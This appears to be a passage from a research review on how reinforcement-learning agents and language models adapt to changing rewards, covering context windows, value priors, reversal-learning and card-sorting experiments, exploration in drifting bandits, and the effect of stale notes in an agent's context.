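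The instability measure would not detect the resulting failure. An agent whose return falls once in 100 episodes and then stays low but positive has an instability of only 1 per cent. An agent that searches for the new goal could have several more falls, and so a higher instability, before recovering fully. Discounting one bad episode is right on a fixed task but delays the agent's response after a change.

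The written predictions could still help a model trained on changing tasks, because a run of high predictions followed by low rewards would be a clear sign that something had changed. The main experiments kept each test task fixed, so they don't show whether the model can use this sign. Zhang and colleagues also report robustness to dynamics and observations outside the training distribution, but that alone doesn't test whether the model adapts to a change within a lifetime.

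Berkes and colleagues instead combine the context with a learned prior estimate of value, using Bayesian inference. The simplest form of such a combination shows what a prior can contribute. If the prior estimate $\mu_0$ carries as much weight as $k$ observations, then after $n$ observations with average $\bar x$ the combined estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{k\mu_0 + n\bar x}{k+n}.$$

If the prior estimate for A is 0.5 and has the weight of ten pulls, it has only a tenth of the weight of the full record of 100 pulls before the drop. The estimate still takes about 100 further pulls to fall to 0.5, so the prior does not speed up the response.

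With a window of ten pulls, the prior and the evidence have equal weight. The prior halves the standard error, from 0.095 to 0.047, but pulls the estimate for a good A down from 0.9 to 0.7. The prior helps if it is accurate and B's average reward is 0.5, but it hurts if B's average reward is 0.8. A value prior can reduce the noise in estimates from a short window. To identify stale evidence in a long window, the method would also have to account for change when it weights the observations.

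### Where the forgetting should happen

In principle, a longer history can't harm a model that makes the best possible use of it, because the model could ignore the extra part. The model could also apply any window, filter or retrieval rule that relies only on the history. Removing history before the model reads it therefore helps only if the model uses its context badly or can't read the whole history.

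A model trained only on fixed tasks is likely to use a longer history badly after a change, and the safest of these remedies is a window that keeps only recent history. Choosing its length requires a rough idea of the hazard rate, which is how often the environment changes, but any fixed window eventually drops stale evidence. Selecting history by past reward can keep stale evidence for longer than an ordinary context would. The published gains from filtering and retrieval come from fixed tasks, so they don't show that either method is safer than a window after a change.

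A short window could do more harm than good for a model trained on changing tasks, because it would remove the evidence the model needs in order to learn how often the environment changes and to recognise a regime that returns. It makes more sense to give such a model a long history and let it weigh the evidence, with an external memory for whatever no longer fits in the context.

Researchers could test which approach a particular model needs by running the same frozen agent with several context lengths, none longer than those in its training, on bandits with known hazard rates. If its dynamic regret kept falling as the context grew, it would not need external forgetting. If regret was lowest at a short context, and that best length increased as changes became rarer, the model would be averaging over old regimes and a window would help.

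## What language models do when feedback changes

The models in the earlier sections learned from records of actions and rewards, and those records shaped their assumptions about change. A general language model learns mostly from ordinary text. Nobody chose a hazard rate for its training, and it is hard to predict what rate, if any, its choices will reflect when its prompt contains a list of wins and losses.

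Besides actions and rewards, a language model's context can contain instructions and the model's own earlier summaries and conclusions. The instructions can include a one-sentence warning that the better option may change, whereas a network trained on bandits has to learn this from many examples. A written conclusion can have the opposite effect by keeping an old belief in the context after the rewards that supported it are gone.

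Run and Ding include language models only when they act, receive feedback and act again, which rules out chatbot memory and one-shot prompting. The fine-tuned Llama agent on Frozen Lake met this condition, but it had practiced with changing maps during training. Most of the models below had no such practice.

### Two planets that swap places

The closest counterpart to the running example is reversal learning, in which the better option becomes the worse one. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2. Each model chose between planets E and V for 250 trials, winning or losing 100 coins each time. The prompt included every earlier choice and outcome, a warning that the better planet might change several times, and an instruction to reply with a single letter.

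The chances of a win on E and V were 80 and 20 per cent, 50 and 50, or 20 and 80. The odds changed once the model had picked the target planet in at least 7 of its last 10 choices, or after 16 trials if it had not done so by then. A fixed schedule went through the three settings in order, and a random schedule drew the next setting at random from the other two. Each model played 200 runs on each schedule.

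| Agent | Schedule | Switches after a loss | Trials on the old planet after a change | Wins in 250 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 3.5% | 19.6 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 3.8% | 27.4 | 118 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Fixed | 23.5% | 7.2 | 126 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Random | 21.0% | 10.1 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 24.1% | 7.3 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 20.9% | 10.9 | 131 |
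| People | Listed separately | 49.5% | 2.9 | 137 |

A learner can have good reason to stay after a single loss. Suppose a Bayesian learner ignores the tied setting and expects the planets to swap about once every 12 trials. After a long run of wins, one loss leaves the odds at about 2 to 1 in favour of the old planet, and a second loss reverses them to about 1 to 2. The learner therefore leaves after two losses in a row, which takes 2.8 trials on average if the old planet now wins a fifth of the time. People took about that long. Gemini and GPT took seven trials or more, so they were slower than both the Bayesian learner and people. DeepSeek's averages exceed 16 trials, the longest a setting could last, so its runs on the old planet must often have continued through later changes.

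The total number of wins is harder to interpret. The two chances always add up to 1, so choosing by coin toss would win 125 times on average. On the fixed schedule, an agent that never switched planets would win roughly 100 to 115 times, because the setting changes sooner when the agent is choosing well, so it spends more time on the worse planet. DeepSeek won only 84 times. Its few switches probably came so late that the planet it left was about to become the better choice again, which would make switching late worse than never switching.

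Wang and colleagues conclude that unpredictability made the models more rigid, since they stayed longer on the old planet under the random schedule even though they lost less reward. A simpler explanation is that the paper's formula, as written, counts some correct choices as persistence. On the random schedule, a quarter of the settings with a better planet restore the previous better one after a tie, so staying there is the right choice. This never happens on the fixed schedule. Runs of about 20 trials in those cases would account for the whole increase in persistence for Gemini and GPT.

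The researchers also fitted learning models to the choices, with separate learning rates for gains and losses. On the fixed schedule, DeepSeek's rate was 0.42 for gains and 0.03 for losses. Gemini's rates were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26, but it nearly always chose the planet with the higher estimated value. Slow switching may therefore have different causes in different language models. Wang and colleagues caution, however, that these numbers describe the choices and may not correspond to the language models' internal processes.

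*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), an earlier study by the same researchers, found that language models also rarely switched options after a loss when the rewards were fixed. With settings that made the output nearly deterministic, DeepSeek switched after 2 per cent of losses, Gemini-2.5 after 1 per cent and GPT-4.1 after 10 per cent. Settings that made the output much more random raised Gemini's figure to 51 per cent, but it then chose the better option only 65 per cent of the time, down from 98 per cent.

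Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues found in *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters* that language models learn more from better-than-expected outcomes than from worse ones. The asymmetry disappeared when the prompt did not imply that the model had made the choices. To test this effect on reversals, one could present the same record as another player's choices and see whether the model recommends switching sooner.

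### When one error is enough

A loss on a planet may be bad luck, but if the correct response always pays, a single error after a long run of successes shows that the rule has changed. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, built such a task from four nonsense words, such as "baf". For each word, either "left" or "right" was correct and earned $25 or $5. After each block of 15 to 32 trials, the correct response flipped for all four words without notice. A session had 10 to 16 blocks and up to 320 trials. After a flip, an agent that relearns each word separately makes an error on every one, while an agent that infers that all the words have flipped can get the other three right after one error.

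Zeng and Wang ran 30 sessions with each of eleven open-weight Llama and Qwen models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion weights, and 27 sessions with four proprietary models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared the models with 41 people. They classed a session as showing inference if the model did significantly better than chance on the first new word after the one that revealed the flip. In those sessions, accuracy dropped to nearly zero at the flip and rose on the next trial to about 80 per cent for models and over 90 per cent for people. In the models' other sessions, accuracy recovered gradually. Inference was less common in models than in people, and more common in larger models than in smaller ones.

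The sudden recovery partly reflects how the researchers sorted the sessions. With 12 flips, a model needs at least 10 correct answers on the critical trial to pass the test, so a session with 9 counts as showing no inference. Zeng and Wang also filtered the human sample, excluding 17 of the 58 people for scoring below 80 per cent overall. Someone who relearned each word after a single error would make four errors in an average block and score about 83 per cent, so the threshold probably removed many people who relearned slowly.

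The task was also easier for the models than a bandit task. According to the paper's methods, the prompt recorded the correct response on every trial, whatever the model had chosen, so the model got the right answer without having to explore and never saw a record of its own mistakes. The same two rules also kept alternating. From the third block onwards, the context therefore contained earlier examples of the rule that had just returned, and a model could recover by finding them. This makes the task largely a test of recognising a rule that has appeared before.

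Predicting from someone else's record of choices can differ greatly from acting on one's own. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, including one with reversals. When Centaur made its own choices in a two-armed bandit with a reversal, it shifted only weakly, on average over 32 runs, away from the option that was no longer rewarded. In some runs it kept choosing that option throughout. Training on records that contained changes was not enough to make Centaur adapt reliably here, perhaps because it was trained to predict people's choices and not to earn rewards. According to the paper, a simple model that repeats choices can predict people's behaviour in this task reasonably well.

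Zeng and Wang fine-tuned open-weight models on sessions with flips and tested them on new words. Inference became more common after this training. They did not train a comparison group on sessions with a single fixed rule, so the result doesn't show that the flips were necessary for the improvement.

### Sorting cards by a hidden rule

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists use to measure flexibility, the player matches cards by colour, shape or number. The player has to work out the rule from feedback, and the rule changes without notice. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) gave language models 102 trials with each of 30 prompts, all of which mentioned that the rule would change during the experiment. With more turns under a rule, the models did not become more accurate or make fewer errors from applying the old rule. But the study also found that the models could not infer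 a rule from the feedback. Because they failed to learn the task, their persistent errors are only weak evidence about how they treat outdated feedback.

Later models do much better. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, with three runs per condition. The models saw the full history and could reason for up to 4,000 tokens before each answer. In the easier version of the card-matching game, the rule changed after five correct matches in a row, and the game ended after six rules or 64 guesses. The score for each completed rule was five divided by the number of guesses it took. When the cards were described in text, the best models matched or exceeded the 11 human participants, who averaged 0.82 without a written history and 0.86 with one.

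A high score in this game doesn't prove that a player learned of the change from an error, because the rule changes after every fifth correct match and a player could learn to expect it. If every card pointed to a different answer under each rule, a perfect player who waited for an error would average about 0.79 over a session, while one who dropped the old rule right after the fifth match would average about 0.90. People with a written history scored between the two, so some may have anticipated the changes, although cards that fit several rules could also have raised their scores. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) used a 64-round version that was also predictable, with the rule changing after eight correct answers in a row. Zeng and Wang's task avoids this problem by using random block lengths.

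Weaker models had trouble keeping the new rule. When the cards were shown as images, most of their errors came after they had found the right rule. The models drifted away from it or went back to a rule that the feedback had excluded. A measure that stopped at the first correct choice after a change would miss these errors.

The card results look much better than the planet results, and there are two obvious explanations. One is that card feedback is certain, so a single error on a rule that has been working proves that the rule has changed. The other is that Haznitrama and colleagues let their models reason at length, while Wang and colleagues allowed only a one-letter answer. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the second explanation. In a task that separates gathering evidence from drawing conclusions, extended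 reasoning made models much better at drawing conclusions. Running the planet task on the same models with and without written reasoning would show how much of the slowness reasoning removes.

### Trying an abandoned option again

A model cannot learn that an option has recovered by reasoning about a record that does not contain the recovery, so it has to try the option again. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on simple bandits with the whole history in the prompt. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when it reasoned step by step from a history that the researchers had summarised for it. Park and colleagues applied the standard measure of regret to language models in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024). Low regret against the best fixed option would not show whether a model keeps adapting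 to change, since an agent that never leaves A in the running example has no such regret.

Newer models explore better, but the improvement is smaller when rewards change. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a bandit with four options and 300 rounds. The average rewards started at 20, 40, 60 and 80, then drifted at random with a pull towards 50, so on average half of any initial lead disappeared within about 42 rounds. Because there was no single change point, the study did not count errors after a change. Each prompt gave the full history as structured data. The study ran GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and DeepSeek-V3 with and without a request to think aloud, o3-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash with varying amounts of built-in reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1. Each version played 15 times and was compared with a group of 31 people.

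The researchers estimated an uncertainty bonus from each agent's choices. The bonus is positive if the agent favours options whose rewards are more uncertain. In a simpler bandit with two fixed options, reasoning raised this bonus to human levels or above in some models. In the drifting bandit, reasoning also raised the bonus for most models, but not enough to produce effective exploration. The bonus remained negative for Gemini-2.0-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, so they tended to avoid the most uncertain options. This tendency hurts performance when rewards drift, because an option becomes more uncertain the longer it goes untried.

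Models without reasoning lost reward much faster than people did. Models with reasoning had losses close to human levels in some conditions. People also did better than three standard bandit algorithms, whose guarantees apply only to fixed rewards.

Work on language models that improve from numerical rewards in their prompts is also relevant if those rewards change. Run and Ding cite Song and colleagues (2025) both as an example of such agents and when discussing changes in rewards and preferences. These citations don't show that the rewards changed during a run, so they aren't evidence about whether the models recover from such a change.

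### Describing a change without acting on it

A model that stays with the old option may have failed to detect the change, or it may be able to describe the change correctly and still make the old choice. The second possibility is realistic, since a 2025 study of bandits and simple games, described in *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026), found that language models chose greedily and often failed to act on knowledge they already had. The reversal experiments do not show how often each failure occurs. Wang and colleagues recorded only the letter of the chosen option, which is the same in both cases.

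Zeng and Wang examined the models' internal activity and found that, in sessions that showed inference, the two rules corresponded to a more consistent direction in the network's hidden states, whatever word the model was reading. The difference was already prominent before the next word appeared. Training the higher layers only to strengthen this kind of pattern made inference 2.7 times as common. However, this training used labels for the current rule, so it also gave the network information about which rule applied. The analysis of hidden states included only trials with correct answers, so it can't show whether the hidden states reflected the flip on trials where the model still gave the old answer.

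A behavioural test would be simpler. After each outcome, the evaluator makes two copies of the context, then asks the model in one which option is now more likely to be rewarded and in the other to choose an option. Using separate copies prevents the question from influencing the choice. Suppose B has replaced A as the better option. If the model names B but chooses A, it can produce the right estimate but doesn't act on it. If it names A and chooses A, it has probably not detected the change. Telling the model that this is the last trial removes any reason to explore, so a mismatch can't be a deliberate check of the worse option.

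Harris and Slivkins (2026), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, similarly divide the problem by testing exploration and exploitation separately. Haznitrama and colleagues may already have suitable data on detection and action, because they prompted the model for its reasoning and a short summary at every turn. Researchers could compare the rule named in each summary with the card the model chose.

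Wang and colleagues suggest making a model explain what a loss implies about the current situation. This could help a model that overlooks losses, but a model that already gives the right explanation and still makes the wrong choice would need something that ties the choice to the explanation.

### Lessons that outlast their evidence

At pull 100 in the running example, an agent could truthfully write "A is the better option" in its notes. After A's payoff drops, the old successes gradually leave a limited context window, but the note can stay in it indefinitely.

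A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the context holds the last $W$ pulls of A, and the agent treats the note as equivalent to $k$ extra pulls with a success rate of 0.9. After $n$ pulls at the new rate of 0.1, the earlier formula for the estimate of A's rate with a window becomes

$$0.9 - 0.8\,\frac{n}{W+k}, \qquad n \le W.$$

This estimate reaches B's rate of 0.5 after $(W+k)/2$ pulls, so with a window of 40, a note that counts as 20 pulls delays the switch from about 20 pulls to about 30. If the note counts as 60 pulls, the estimate never falls below 0.58 on average, because the window cannot hold enough failures to outweigh the note. The agent stays with A indefinitely, whereas the learner that averages its whole history would switch after about 100 pulls. A short window limits the influence of stale pulls, but it also gives a permanent note more weight in the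 estimate.

The wording of the note matters because a conclusion can omit the information needed to judge it later. "A succeeded on 90 of its first 100 pulls" shows when the evidence was collected and how much there was. If a Bayesian learner with a hazard rate of 0.01 read this 50 steps later, without having tried A since, it would put the chance that A was still good at about 68 per cent. "A is the better option" gives the learner no basis for lowering its confidence in this way. An agent that regularly rewrites its notes may also copy the old lesson into each new summary, where it looks recent.

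A note that A no longer works can last even longer than a note in favour of A, because it keeps the agent from trying A again. An agent that follows the favourable note sees the failures that contradict it.

None of the experiments above measured how long a model follows a lesson that is no longer true. Haznitrama and colleagues added automatic notes to the card game, but these restated the current situation at every turn. The notes helped fairly consistently, although even the clearest gain, on the harder image version, fell just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.052$). Up-to-date notes can therefore be useful, but the experiment did not test outdated ones. Run and Ding list stress tests with stale context among the field's research needs. The value of $k$ for real language models is still unknown, as is how it depends on a note's date or wording.

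An evaluator could estimate the note's weight by giving a frozen model the same recent failures with no note, an undated note, a dated note, and a note followed by a correction. The evaluator could also delete the note after the model had used it, along with any earlier replies that repeated the lesson. If a model with a window of 40 switched away from A after 20 failures without the note and after 35 with it, the formula would put the note's weight at about 30 pulls. This conversion is rough because a language model may not average its evidence, but it would let the evaluator directly compare different ways of writing the same lesson.
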